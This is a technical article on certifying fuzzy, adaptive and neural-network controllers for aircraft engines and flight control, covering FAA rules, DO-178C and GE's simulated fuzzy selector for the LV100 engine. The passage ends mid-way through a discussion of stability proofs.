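# Fuzzy logic, adaptive control and neural networks in aircraft engine and flight control: what could be certified and why

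## Engine and flight controllers, and what certification asks of them

In modern aircraft, a computer called the engine controller sets the fuel flow from the position of the pilot's throttle, and another, the flight controller, converts movements of the stick or wheel into movements of the hinged surfaces on the wings and tail. Most controllers in airline service apply fixed formulas, with numbers that engineers chose before delivery. Researchers and manufacturers have also tried three other kinds: fuzzy controllers, which blend the outputs of if-then rules; adaptive controllers, which change their own settings in operation; and neural networks, which are functions whose many numerical weights are learned from data. Before any controller can be used on airline passenger flights, a regulator, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, must certify it, which means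 finding that the design meets the airworthiness rules.

### How an engine controller works

The engine computer on a modern airliner is a full authority digital engine control, or FADEC. The FAA's *Compliance Criteria for 14 CFR §33.28, Aircraft Engines* (2001), an advisory circular for engine makers, defines a FADEC as a control system whose primary functions are electronic and whose electronic unit has authority over the engine's whole range of power. The usual airliner design has two identical channels, either of which can run the engine alone, and no mechanical backup. The FAA has also certified single-channel systems with a simpler electronic or hydromechanical backup.

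Before computers, mechanical devices did much of this work. On General Electric's I-A jet engine of 1942, a governor adjusted the fuel to hold shaft speed, a stop kept the flow high enough to keep the flame lit, and a schedule limited it to prevent overheating. In the survey *Aircraft Turbine Engine Control Research at NASA Glenn Research Center*, Garg, chief of the control branch there, adds that pilots provided the remaining protection by following cue cards on how to move the throttle. A FADEC performs all of these functions, so the pilot can move the throttle at any rate.

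No sensor can measure thrust in flight, so the controller regulates a quantity that rises and falls with it, usually fan speed or engine pressure ratio (turbine exit pressure divided by inlet pressure). *Control Design for a Generic Commercial Aircraft Engine* (Csank, May and colleagues, 2010) works through a complete example for a simulated 40,000-pound-thrust turbofan. Engineers at Pratt & Whitney reviewed the architecture to keep it realistic. To build the table that converts throttle position into a target, the team adjusted the simulated engine's fuel flow until it produced the desired thrust, recorded the fan speed or pressure ratio, and repeated this across the operating range.

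A proportional-integral loop then drives the measured value towards the target. If r is the target, y the measurement and e = r − y the error, the loop computes a fuel flow

W = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt

The first term responds to the present error. The second adds up past error, so it keeps adjusting the fuel until the error is zero. A proportional term alone would typically leave the engine slightly off its target. Kp and Ki are the gains. In the example, the computer repeats the calculation every 0.015 seconds. Csank and colleagues chose gains that left a gain margin of at least 6 decibels, so the overall gain of the loop could double before the engine began to oscillate. They also left a phase margin above 45 degrees, which is a similar allowance for delay. The designer, and later the certifier, can use these margins to measure how far the loop is from instability.

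This loop is adequate for small throttle movements, but a large movement can damage the engine. If fuel flow rises faster than the compressor can speed up, pressure builds in the combustor and the airflow through the compressor breaks down, which is called a stall or surge. If fuel flow falls too fast, the flame goes out. To prevent this, engineers set upper and lower bounds on the ratio of fuel flow to combustor pressure at each fan speed, called the acceleration and deceleration schedules. Garg also lists limits on the speeds of the fan and core shafts and on turbine temperature, which affects how long the hot parts last. In the example of Csank and colleagues, each limit has its own proportional-integral loop. The shaft speed limits are 110 per cent of the highest speeds that normal flight requires.

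At every step, then, several loops have each computed a fuel flow, and only one value can go to the valve. Min/max selection picks it with a chain of minimum and maximum functions. A simplified chain looks like this:

W_command = max(W_floor, min(W_target, W_acceleration, W_speed, W_temperature))

Suppose the pilot pushes the throttle from idle to full power. In arbitrary units, the target loop computes 100, the acceleration limit 60, the speed limits 90, the temperature limit 85 and the flame-out floor 20. The smallest of the first four is 60, which is above the floor, so the engine receives 60. As the engine speeds up, the acceleration limit rises and control passes to another loop. The order of the minimum and maximum functions matters when limits conflict. Here the maximum comes last, so a floor of 70 would override an acceleration limit of 60.

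The integral terms of the loops that are not in control keep accumulating an error that those loops cannot correct. Engineers call this wind-up and prevent it by feeding the actual fuel command back into the integrator. The scheme is then easy to inspect, because one loop sets the fuel at any instant and an engineer can usually tell which one from a recording.

### Flight controllers and gain scheduling

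A flight controller uses similar feedback loops to control the whole aircraft. Gyroscopes measure how fast the aircraft is pitching, rolling and yawing, and accelerometers measure the loads on it. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, where electrical signals replace the mechanical link between the stick and the control surfaces, the stick position may set a desired pitch rate. The computer compares the desired rate with the measured rate and moves the elevator to remove the difference. If the loops run fast enough, the computer can also steady an aircraft that would otherwise diverge from straight flight within seconds.

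One set of controller gains cannot work for the whole flight. The force on a control surface grows with dynamic pressure, q = ½ρV², where ρ is air density and V is airspeed. Doubling the speed at the same air density roughly quadruples the turning moment from one degree of elevator, so a gain that suits landing would cause violent overcorrection at high speed. Engines also need different gains at sea level and at 40,000 feet, because they respond differently.

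Gain scheduling is the standard remedy. Engineers choose a grid of flight conditions, called breakpoints, tune the controller at each one and store the results. In flight the computer measures, say, altitude and Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) and interpolates among the four nearest breakpoints. If the aircraft is a fraction a of the way between two Mach numbers and a fraction b of the way between two altitudes, the gain is

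K = (1−a)(1−b)K₁ + a(1−b)K₂ + (1−a)b·K₃ + ab·K₄

Halfway between breakpoints in both directions, the interpolated gain is the average of the four stored gains. The method works only if the engine or aircraft behaves almost linearly between breakpoints, which is why Csank and colleagues call the choice of breakpoints critical. They scheduled the thrust loop's gains this way and kept the limiters' gains constant. A scheduled gain may change throughout a flight, but every value it can take can be calculated before takeoff.

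### Fuzzy, adaptive and neural controllers

A fuzzy controller works from rules such as "if speed is far below target, add a lot of fuel". Its categories overlap, so a given shortfall might count as "far below" to degree 0.7 and as "slightly below" to degree 0.3. The controller averages the rules' outputs uᵢ, weighted by those degrees wᵢ, to get u = Σwᵢuᵢ / Σwᵢ. If the two rules call for 10 and 2 units of extra fuel, the engine gets 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 units. With triangular overlaps between categories and a constant output for each rule, this is the same as linear interpolation in a table, so the simplest fuzzy controllers are mathematically close to gain schedules.

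An adaptive controller changes its own settings in response to measured behaviour. In a common form, the computer compares the aircraft's response with that of a reference model, a formula for how the aircraft ought to respond. It then adjusts a gain θ at the rate dθ/dt = −γ·e·∂e/∂θ, where e is the difference between the two responses and γ sets the speed of adjustment. The controller may therefore arrive at a gain that nobody calculated in advance. Gain scheduling uses the gain stored for a given speed and altitude, however badly the aircraft is responding.

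A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a nonlinear function σ. With one hidden layer, the output is y = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b in steps to reduce the network's error on a set of examples. Training ends before delivery in a fixed network, but continues while the system is in use if the network learns online.

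The categories of fuzzy, adaptive and neural controllers overlap. An adaptive controller may contain a neural network, and engineers may tune a fuzzy controller's rules on data. For certification, it is more useful to classify controllers by where their parameters come from and whether those parameters change after delivery.

| Origin of the numbers | Fixed at delivery | Changing in operation |
|---|---|---|
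| Engineers write or calculate them | Gain-scheduled loop; fuzzy controller with hand-written rules | Adaptive controller with a hand-written adjustment formula |
| Training on data sets them | Fixed neural network; fuzzy controller tuned on data | Neural network with online learning |

When a controller's parameters are set by training, it is hard to give a reason for each value. Parameters that change in operation are a separate problem, because the values in use an hour into a flight may not be the ones that were tested.

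### The engine control rule

The US rule for engine controllers, 14 CFR 33.28, took effect in August 1993 without an advisory circular to explain it. Five years later the FAA asked a joint committee of regulators and manufacturers to align it with the European rule. According to the FAA's *Task 16* file, the missing guidance had caused difficulty in certification programmes. Unlike the American rule, the European text also set the benchmark that an electronic control should be at least as safe and reliable as the hydromechanical control it replaced. The FAA set out an equivalent criterion in its 2001 circular, and its *Airworthiness Standards; Engine Control System Requirements* (2008) amended the rule itself to match European standards and industry practice. The guidance for the amended rule is the FAA's *Guidance Material For 14 CFR § 33.28, Engine Control Systems* (2014), which the agency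 lists as active.

The rule specifies what the controller must achieve and leaves the method to the manufacturer. The applicant must show, by test, analysis or both, that the controller keeps the engine within its limits throughout the declared flight envelope, lets the pilot vary thrust with adequate sensitivity and causes no unacceptable oscillation. The FAA interprets sensitivity strictly in its 2014 circular. Pushing the throttle forward should always raise thrust, any reversal needs a safety justification, and stretches where thrust doesn't change are undesirable except at fixed settings such as climb or cruise. An engineer can check that thrust always rises in a table by reading down a column, but would need a mathematical proof or very dense testing to get the same assurance for a neural network with thousands of weights.

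Failures have a paragraph of their own. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), section 33.28(d) requires a fully working system to tolerate any single electrical or electronic fault without loss of thrust control. The FAA accepts "essentially" fault-tolerant designs, since literal tolerance of every single fault could require three channels or perfect fault detection. On an aeroplane's turbine engine, loss of thrust control means that one of three things has happened:

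- the controller can no longer vary thrust between idle and 90 per cent of the maximum rating;
- a fault makes the thrust oscillate beyond an accepted level, for example 10 per cent of take-off thrust from peak to peak;
- the engine can no longer meet the rules on responding to the throttle.

The electronic system should cause no more than one such event in 100,000 engine flight hours.

Overspeed, which can burst a rotor, has a stricter target of less than one uncontrolled event in 100 million hours. Manufacturers usually meet it with an independent protection system, so that an uncontrolled overspeed requires two separate faults. If that system is electronic, its design must allow it to be tested at least once in every engine start-stop cycle. These protection systems are a long-standing example in engine certification of what researchers now call a run-time monitor, a separate, simpler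 function that checks a controller and can limit or replace it.

### Failure categories, assurance levels and the DO-178 chain

Engine rules and aircraft rules classify failures differently. The most severe category for an engine is the hazardous engine effect, which includes an uncontrolled fire, high-energy debris that escapes the casing and an inability to shut the engine down. Major and minor effects rank below it. The scale for the whole aircraft runs from catastrophic to no safety effect, and it determines the software's assurance level, meaning how rigorously the software must be developed. The levels come from DO-178, the American standards body RTCA's standard for assuring airborne software. RTCA published edition B in 1992 and edition C in 2011.

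| Worst effect of a software failure on the aircraft | Level in DO-178C | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: normally loss of the aircraft | A | Every statement and decision, and each condition within a decision |
| Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, possible serious or fatal injuries | B | Every statement and decision |
| Major: significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | C | Every statement |
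| Minor: slight loss of safety margin | D | No set amount |
| No safety effect | E | No requirement |

The FAA normally expects Level A for turbine engine software. An airliner can fly on after one engine stops, but all its engines usually run the same program, so an error in it could remove thrust from all of them at once. A second channel gives no protection if it contains the same error. The FAA still has not required manufacturers to write different software for each channel, as long as they develop it to Level A. Much of the argument that the program contains no hidden design error therefore depends on how the manufacturer developed it.

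Under DO-178, engineers start from a system requirement, for instance that the fuel command must not exceed the value from the core-speed limiter unless the flame-out floor is higher. They turn it into high-level software requirements, and then into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code without further information. They record the links between each level and the next, so that a reviewer can trace each requirement to the code and each piece of code back to a requirement.

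Engineers also derive the tests from the requirements. One test might give the core-speed limiter the lowest value, and another might supply an impossible reading from a failed sensor. The engineers then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. At Level A, tests of the decision "if speed is high and either sensor A or sensor B is valid" must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome on its own. A gap in coverage may reveal a missing test, a missing requirement or code that serves no stated purpose.

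The FAA concedes in its circular that applicants may be unable to prove that software is free of error. It accepts the use of an approved method, at the right level, as satisfying the requirement to minimise errors. Such a method suits a gain schedule well, because engineers can justify each stored value with a calculation. The program that runs a neural network may be a short loop of multiplications and additions, and a handful of tests could exercise every line. But the weights determine almost everything important about the controller's behaviour, and no engineer derived them from a requirement.

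The FAA normally classifies a change to engine control software after approval as a major change to the design. It allows "option-selectable" software, which lets someone choose among alternatives that are already certified, but says that software the operator can modify has generally not been applicable to engine controls. A gain schedule resembles option-selectable software because certifiers can examine all its values beforehand. The circular contains no ruling on a controller that changes its own gains in flight.

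### No mention of fuzzy logic or neural networks

Neither section 33.28, as the 2014 circular reproduces it, nor the circular mentions fuzzy logic, neural networks, adaptive control or machine learning, but this omission is not a ban. For software, the rule requires a development method that the FAA has approved and that matches the criticality of the function, and the FAA commits to considering methods other than its own. A fixed fuzzy controller with hand-written rules could in principle go through DO-178 as ordinary software, with its rules as requirements and its category boundaries as constants in a table.

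The omission is not an endorsement either. The circular directs applicants to three supplements to DO-178C, which cover model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods (mathematical proof about software). There is no supplement for functions that come from training. A manufacturer with a neural network would have to propose a method and persuade the FAA to accept it, at its own expense and with no guarantee of success. The FAA had already noted in 2001 that early documentation is particularly important when a control system is novel or differs from those it has certified before. Fuzzy logic could meet some of the same reluctance because it is unfamiliar, even if it fits the DO-178 chain well. Whether it did has to be judged from individual engines, not from the text of the rule.

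### Certification, military qualification and research flights

Descriptions of unusual controllers often confuse different kinds of approval. Civil certification covers designs that a manufacturer intends to sell, and American rules certify the engine and the aircraft separately. Military services qualify their own equipment against specifications and contracts, and can accept risks that a civil regulator would not, so a military engine may never receive a civil certificate.

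Clearance for a research flight is narrower still. The organisation responsible for the flight clears one aircraft for one set of tests, flown by trained test pilots and often within restricted speeds and altitudes. A conventional controller is usually ready to take over if the experimental one goes wrong. In the early 1980s NASA, the US Air Force and Pratt & Whitney flew a digital engine control on an F-15 fighter. Garg reports that they first ran extensive tests in an altitude chamber to obtain clearance for the flights. He credits the programme with leading to electronic engine controls on military and commercial jets. The clearance covered only the test aircraft, and each later commercial engine needed its own certificate.

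### The claim under test

It is often claimed that fuzzy logic gained acceptance in engine control while neural networks met resistance. The best evidence for this would be a certified engine whose documents show a fuzzy controller setting the fuel flow, together with a record of a regulator or manufacturer rejecting a neural network for a comparable job because it could not be certified. Patents and simulations are much weaker evidence, since they show only that engineers thought an idea worth pursuing. A research flight shows that a controller worked under the test conditions. Entry into military service would be good evidence that engineers and their customers had accepted a design, but not that a civil regulator had.

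The claim would be doubtful if no certified fuzzy engine control could be found, or if a regulator had approved a fixed neural network for a similarly critical function. It would also need revision if approvals followed the other distinctions, with regulators approving fixed controllers but not changing ones, whatever they were called.

A controller's absence from service is weak evidence that it could not be certified, because manufacturers abandon ideas for many reasons. From 1975 to 1978 the US Air Force and NASA sponsored work on multivariable control, which adjusts several engine variables together, and it ran successfully on an F100 fighter engine in NASA's altitude chambers. By Garg's account, studies concluded that the performance gain did not justify the design's complexity. Later research contributed to a successful multivariable control on the F-135, the engine of the F-35 fighter.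 A neural controller that never reached production may also have been dropped because its benefits did not justify its complexity, so its absence is evidence that it could not be certified only where there is a record of why the manufacturer dropped it.

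## The LV100 engine and a fuzzy replacement for its selection logic

General Electric worked on a fuzzy engine controller in the early 1990s. The fullest account of it is Chiang's master's thesis, *Fuzzy Logic Mode Selection for a Recuperative Turboshaft Engine* (1992), written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a second supervisor at General Electric. Chiang replaced the LV100 engine's min/max selection with fuzzy rules and compared the two in simulation. The LV100 was a gas turbine for an armoured vehicle of about sixty tons, so no aviation regulator had to approve it.

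Fuzzy control was not new by then. The history table in Lee's *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems* (1990) includes a steam engine that Mamdani and Assilian controlled in 1974. *Fuzzy Logic Controllers*, Bonissone's summary from General Electric's research laboratory, lists auto-focus cameras, subway trains, cranes and automatic transmissions among later uses.

### The engine and its ten controllers

The LV100 was a joint entry by General Electric and Textron Lycoming in a US Army competition. Gas turbines accelerated about as well as diesels but had historically burned more fuel at idle and part load. To reduce that fuel use, the designers added a recuperator, a heat exchanger that uses exhaust heat to warm the compressed air before combustion, and a variable nozzle, a ring of vanes that regulates airflow to the power turbine. The power turbine drives the vehicle's gearbox and is on a separate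 shaft from the engine's core, which contains the compressor and the turbine that drives it.

The controller therefore sets the fuel flow and the nozzle angle. More fuel gives more power. Closing the nozzle makes the engine hotter and more efficient, up to the point where heat damages it. The recuperator makes the engine harder to slow down because it keeps returning heat after the fuel flow falls. A simple controller would respond by cutting the fuel further, and could put out the flame.

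Ten low-level controllers shared the work:

| Task | Number of controllers |
|---|---|
| Follow the driver's throttle and hold the best temperature (the governor) | 1 |
| Keep core speed above its minimum and below its maximum | 2 |
| Keep power turbine speed above its minimum and below its maximum | 2 |
| Limit the temperature at the recuperator inlet | 1 |
| Limit the acceleration of the core | 1 |
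| Take over some of these tasks when the nozzle is fully open or fully closed | 3 |

The temperature limiter protected more than the recuperator. The engine's designers had found that they could use this one temperature measurement to infer temperatures elsewhere in the engine and the compressor's stall margin.

Each controller calculated a rate at which fuel flow should rise or fall. The min/max ladder chose one rate, and an integrator added up the chosen rates over time to produce the fuel flow. Switching controllers could not make the fuel flow jump, but it could abruptly change the rate at which the flow rose or fell. Chiang wanted to smooth those changes.

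He also thought the ladder was hard to read, because part of the selection logic was hidden inside the controllers. To keep a controller from being selected, the designers adjusted its gain until it produced a rate so extreme that the ladder would discard it. Chiang's selector instead worked out the engine's condition from its sensors and set each controller's influence accordingly.

### How the fuzzy selector works

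The selector reads three signals and sorts each into overlapping categories. Recuperator inlet temperature can be normal or high. Power turbine speed can be low, normal or high. Core acceleration can be negative, zero, positive low or positive high. A membership function gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a reading belongs to a category.

Two temperatures, three speeds and four accelerations make 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 combinations, and Chiang wrote one rule for each. Engineers say that a rule "fires" when all its conditions hold to some degree above zero. The degree of the whole rule is that of its weakest condition:

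αᵢ = min(μ_temperature, μ_speed, μ_acceleration)

In a textbook fuzzy controller, each rule also has a fuzzy output, such as "a large increase". The computer cuts the top off that output's membership function at height αᵢ, overlays the results from all the rules and reduces the combined shape to one number, often its centre of mass. Chiang took a shorter route. Each of his rules holds a row of weights wᵢⱼ, one for each controller j. If controller j asks for a fuel rate uⱼ, rule i gives

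rᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼuⱼ

and the selector then takes the usual fuzzy average of the rules, r = Σᵢ αᵢrᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ. It treats the nozzle rates in the same way. To keep the table manageable, Chiang switched off five of the ten controllers: the two that guarded core speed and the three for a fully open or closed nozzle. Six of the 24 rows show how he shared influence among the other five.

| Temperature / turbine speed / core acceleration | Governor | Turbine maximum | Turbine minimum | Temperature limiter | Acceleration limiter |
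|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal / normal / positive high | 0.40 | – | – | – | 0.60 |
| normal / normal / positive low | 1.00 | – | – | – | – |
| normal / low / zero | 0.30 | – | 0.70 | – | – |
| high / normal / positive high | 0.06 | – | – | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| high / normal / zero | 0.65 | – | – | 0.35 | – |
| high / low / zero | 0.16 | – | 0.67 | 0.17 | – |

Suppose that temperature and turbine speed are fully normal, and that acceleration is "positive high" to degree 0.25 and "positive low" to degree 0.75. The governor asks for 10 units of fuel rate and the acceleration limiter for 2. (The degrees and the requests are invented, but the weights are Chiang's.) Two rules fire. The rule for high acceleration gives 0.40 × 10 + 0.60 × 2 = 5.2, and the rule for low acceleration gives 10. The selector's output is

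r = 0.25 × 5.2 + 0.75 × 10 = 8.8

A minimum selector would have given 2.

### What blending does to a limit

The acceleration limiter has only 15 per cent of the influence in this example. As acceleration rises, its share grows to 60 per cent, but the blended output is still 5.2 rather than the limiter's own value of 2. A limiter in the blend can only move the output towards its value, whereas the ladder can apply that value in full.

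The difference matters more when a limiter wants to cut the fuel. Keep the same accelerations and requests, but let temperature be "normal" to degree 0.6 and "high" to degree 0.4, with the temperature limiter asking for a cut of 4 units. Four rules now fire:

| Temperature / acceleration | Degree αᵢ | Fuel rate rᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| normal / positive high | 0.25 | 5.2 |
| normal / positive low | 0.60 | 10 |
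| high / positive high | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| high / positive low | 0.40 | −0.22 |

The weighted sum is 7.32 and the degrees add up to 1.5, so the selector adds fuel at a rate of 7.32/1.5, or 4.9. A minimum selector would have used the temperature limiter's output and reduced fuel.

Feedback corrects some of this, since the limiter commands a larger cut as the temperature rises, but it may not correct all of it. When the engine is running hot at a steady speed and the driver demands more power, the governor has a weight of 0.65 and the temperature limiter 0.35. If the governor commands an increase of 10 units, the limiter has to command a cut of 18.6 just to keep the fuel flow constant. A proportional-integral limiter commands a lasting cut only while the temperature is above its target, so the engine can settle too hot for as long as the governor keeps commanding more fuel.

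A weighted average therefore cannot by itself enforce a limit that the engine must never exceed. The designer could set the limiter's target well below the true limit, which would sacrifice some performance, or put a hard limit after the blend. In Chiang's design, the integrated command still passed through the original minimum and maximum fuel-flow schedules, which were hard limits that guarded against flame-out and excessive acceleration. The design had no similar limit on temperature after the selector.

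Chiang also kept minimum selection in three of the 24 modes to get good behaviour on large decelerations. In these modes the selector took the lowest of the fuel rates from the active controllers. All three apply when the core is slowing. In the first, turbine speed is high and temperature is normal; in the second, temperature is high and turbine speed is normal; in the third, both are high.

### The simulation tests

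Chiang ran the tests on General Electric's model of the engine, which calculates pressure, temperature and energy part by part. To run in real time, the model made only one pass at solving its equations in each step, and Chiang judged the resulting errors negligible. He compared three configurations: the original controllers and ladder, the fuzzy selector combined with conventional controllers, and the fuzzy selector combined with fuzzy low-level controllers.

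The first test lasted ten minutes. The gearbox engaged after 5 seconds, the driver called for full power at 30 seconds, and the engine returned to idle at 400 seconds. With the original control, the power turbine did not reach full speed in the 370 seconds available. The nozzle had reached the end of its travel, and the automatic gearbox shifted repeatedly between fifth and sixth gear. The fuzzy selector did not have this problem with either set of controllers.

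The conventional scheme was a weak baseline because it could not reach full speed in six minutes. Chiang suspected that its core speed controllers were responsible, since his own design lacked them, but he switched them off, repeated the test and found no large difference. He had also changed the compensation of the temperature sensor, and for the version with fuzzy controllers he altered the minimum fuel schedule and the nozzle's lower limit. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the selection logic, and better tuning of the ladder might have produced some of the same gains.

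For the second set of tests, a simulated driver followed three speed profiles from the 600-hour test planned for each engine. The fuzzy versions used less fuel than the original control:

| Profile | Fuzzy selector, conventional controllers | Fuzzy selector, fuzzy controllers |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1,380 seconds | 5.06% less | 5.61% less |
| Second, 1,440 seconds | 7.59% less | 7.62% less |
| Third, 1,620 seconds | No figure | 2.52% less |

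The missing figure is from a run that became invalid after 685 seconds, when the vehicle braked and the simulated power turbine began to turn backwards. Chiang attributed the savings to the nozzle staying within its range of travel, which let the engine run closer to its most efficient temperature.

With the fuzzy selector and conventional controllers, core speed exceeded its 95 per cent limit about 40 seconds into the first test. Chiang had removed the controller that enforced that limit because he judged that core speed did not overshoot unacceptably without it. The same version also made the vehicle's speed oscillate during part of the first profile. The version with fuzzy controllers performed better, but its speeds and temperatures oscillated after the engine had returned to idle. Chiang traced this to a badly tuned turbine speed controller but ran out of time to fix it.

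He acknowledged that the faster response and the fuel saving had probably both reduced the stall margin, and that some of the controllers he had removed might prove necessary. An engine that accelerates faster because it runs closer to a stall has less of the protection that a certifier would want to see.

### Tuning by hand

Chiang found the weights by trial and error, running the ten-minute test, checking the traces and adjusting the weights before each new run. He found, for example, that a controller limiting the power turbine's speed needed about twice the governor's weight to keep that speed within range. The finished table contains 51 weights, and he could also adjust the category boundaries. A conventional proportional-integral controller has far fewer settings.

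This method did not work for the temperature limiter. The engine overheated on every rapid change of power, and Chiang eventually replaced the limiter with a fuzzy one. So even the version with "conventional" controllers appears to have contained a fuzzy temperature limiter.

The fuzzy low-level controllers work from grids. A full grid sorts the error and its rate of change into seven categories each, from "negative high" to "positive high", and each of the 49 cells specifies a change in fuel flow. In the grids for the temperature and acceleration limiters, Chiang entered zeros in some cells that he left empty for the turbine speed controller. An empty cell leaves the controller out of the average, whereas a zero is averaged in as no change and so reduces any fuel increase from the other controllers. The zeros made the limiters stronger, but the limiters still could not override the governor.

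No calculation shows why a given weight should be 0.34 and not 0.30, but a reviewer could still read the table and question a row. In the mode "high / low / zero", for example, the engine is hot but the turbine is too slow to power accessories such as the cooling system. The table gives 0.67 of the influence to the controller that would raise the speed and 0.17 to the temperature limiter, which is a debatable priority.

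Chiang knew of no way to determine the stability of the complete system except by simulation, and he said the same of the conventional selector. Engineers could analyse a simplified model at one operating point, but the result would not cover the transitions between points. The conventional selector therefore had the advantage of a record of use, but not of a mathematical proof of stability.

### The patent and the engine's later history

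General Electric applied for a patent in July 1992, two months after Chiang submitted his thesis, and refiled in 1994. *Fuzzy hierarchical controller for a turboshaft engine* (Bonissone, Chiang and colleagues), the version granted in 1998, has the same table of weights as the thesis. The inventors argue that blending steers the fuel rate away from the boundaries of the safe range, whereas the ladder lets it reach a boundary and then clips it. They repeat the claims of better response and lower fuel consumption, but not Chiang's warning about stall margin. They also write that the low-level controllers need no modification, although Chiang had to replace one.

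The patent's claims cover "a turboshaft or an aircraft engine", but only in the version with fuzzy low-level controllers. It contains no aircraft data. *Industrial applications of fuzzy logic at General Electric*, a 1995 paper in the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, describes a General Electric project as "turboshaft aircraft engine control", which may well be the same work. A reader who saw only the paper's summary or the patent's abstract could easily mistake this work on a simulated tank engine for a fuzzy controller on an aircraft.

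The engine went further than the fuzzy selector. The Army chose a later model, the LV100-5, for the M1 Abrams tank and the Crusader howitzer. According to GE Aerospace's *GE and Honeywell Begin Testing of LV100-5 Engine For Abrams-Crusader Common Engine* (2001), Honeywell was responsible for that model's control system, and production was due to begin in 2004. GE (2002) announced in June that the first complete engine had run for 15 minutes in a test. The LV100-5 never replaced the existing engine in the Abrams. Bowman's *AGT1500*, an article for Honeywell, states that the company's older AGT1500 has powered every M1 Abrams. General Electric let the patent by Bonissone and colleagues lapse in September 2002 by not paying the maintenance fee. The lapse proves little by itself, but it suggests that the fuzzy selector was not important to the company's products.

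On this evidence, General Electric simulated and patented a fuzzy selector for the LV100. Nothing in the thesis, the patent or the later announcements shows it running on a real engine, entering service or being submitted to a regulator.

### Compiling fuzzy rules into a table

A related General Electric patent, *Compilation of rule bases for fuzzy logic control* (Bonissone, Comly and Dausch, 2000), bears more directly on certification. A fuzzy controller ordinarily evaluates all its rules whenever an input changes, which takes memory and computing power. The patent, which General Electric first applied for in 1991, describes three methods for doing most or all of that work before delivery.

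The simplest method uses only the rule that applies most strongly. The engineer divides each input's range at the points where neighbouring membership functions cross. Within each resulting cell one rule dominates and, as long as the rules' outputs are symmetrical, the controller's output is constant. The computer therefore stores only one number per cell, or 5³ = 125 numbers for three inputs with five categories each. To get the output, it finds the right cell and reads the number, without executing any rules.

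A finer table accounts for overlapping categories by placing its boundaries where each membership function falls to zero. An input with five categories then has nine zones, five where one category applies and four where two overlap. Three such inputs give 9³ = 729 cells. Where several rules apply, the cell holds the unweighted average of their outputs.

That average is an approximation. In the LV100 example, averaging the two rows of weights gives the governor 0.70 and the acceleration limiter 0.30 throughout the overlap, so the output is 7.6 instead of 8.8. As acceleration rises, the output steps from 10 to 7.6 and then to 5.2, whereas the full calculation would change it smoothly. A coarse table brings back some of the abruptness that Chiang was trying to remove. A table built the same way for his three signals would need 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 cells, each with five weights, and the three modes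 that use minimum selection would need separate treatment. Neither patent describes a compiled version of his selector.

The third method is exact. Each cell holds a list of the rules that apply there, and the computer executes only those. In the inventors' example, it executes at most eight of the 125 rules, and three on average, and the method uses an extra 2,950 bytes of memory.

Bonissone describes how the company's engineers would develop the rules with an interpreter, a program that lets them trace how each rule affects the output. After checking stability or robustness, they would compile the rules into a table and deliver it with a simpler program to read it. The stated purpose was to run fuzzy controllers on small, cheap processors. Neither patent mentions certification.

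A certifier could still treat the result as ordinary software. The delivered program compares sensor readings with stored boundaries and looks up a value, much as a gain schedule does. Under DO-178, an engineer could write each cell as a requirement that specifies the output for given ranges of inputs such as temperature and speed. Tests could cover all 125 or 729 cells and every boundary between them. The table does not change in flight, and a reviewer can trace each entry to one rule or to the average of a few.

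Those checks would establish that the program reproduces the table, but not that the table is safe for the engine. A program that reproduced Chiang's weights correctly would still let core speed overshoot as it did in his simulation, so the manufacturer would also have to show by analysis and engine tests that the engine stays within its limits.

Compilation also depends on having few inputs. Ten inputs with nine zones each would need a table of about 3.5 billion cells, whether or not the rules were fuzzy. An engineer could tabulate a fixed neural network with only three inputs in much the same way, by calculating its output at each point of a grid and checking how far the output deviates between those points.

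## Other fuzzy controllers and whether any was certified

Three other engine makers followed General Electric in publishing fuzzy controls between 1995 and 2000: SNECMA in France, and AlliedSignal and Pratt & Whitney in the United States. In the same years a researcher at Raytheon Aircraft wrote fuzzy rules for the elevator and throttle of small aircraft.

### SNECMA's blend of two controllers

SNECMA's 1995 study concerned the M88-2, the engine of the Rafale fighter. It combined a controller that sought thrust with another that kept the engine away from a stall. Fuzzy rules set a weight w between 0 and 1, and the engine received the mixture

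u = w·u_thrust + (1 − w)·u_stall

SNECMA tested the scheme only on linear models, which approximate an engine's response to small changes around one operating point. A stall is most likely during large, fast throttle movements, when these models are least accurate.

The study's author warned that a mixture of two stable controllers may be unstable. To see why, let x₁ and x₂ be the errors in two engine variables, such as a shaft speed and a pressure. Suppose that the first controller makes them change according to the matrix [−1 10; 0 −1], where the semicolon separates the rows, and the second according to [−1 0; 10 −1]:

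| Controller | Rate of change of x₁ | Rate of change of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First | −x₁ + 10x₂ | −x₂ |
| Second | −x₁ | 10x₁ − x₂ |
| Half of each | −x₁ + 5x₂ | 5x₁ − x₂ |

With the first controller, x₂ decays by itself. At first x₂ pushes x₁ up for a while, but x₁ then decays too. The second controller does the same with x₁ and x₂ swapped. Both matrices have −1 as a repeated eigenvalue, and an eigenvalue is a rate of growth, so a negative one means decay.

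In the half-and-half mixture, each error makes the other grow. The averaged matrix has eigenvalues 4 and −6. If both errors start at 1 and time is in seconds, they grow about 55-fold in the first second. For a mixture with weight w, the eigenvalues are −1 ± 10√(w(1−w)), so every mixture with w between about 0.01 and 0.99 is unstable.

These numbers are deliberately extreme and do not describe the M88-2. The example also needs two actuators, such as fuel flow and nozzle area. With two variables, one actuator and simple feedback of both variables, a constant mixture of stable controllers is always stable, but this is not guaranteed with three variables.

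Min/max selection has a related weakness. If the selector switched very rapidly between these two controllers, giving each half the time, the errors would grow much as they do when the two are averaged.

### Methods for proving stability

One way to rule out such behaviour is to find a Lyapunov function, a measure of the total error that always falls. A common choice is V = xᵀPx, where x is the list of errors and P is a matrix that makes V positive whenever any error remains. If controller i alone gives the matrix Aᵢ, then for a blend with weights wᵢ

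dV/dt = Σ wᵢ · xᵀ(AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ)x

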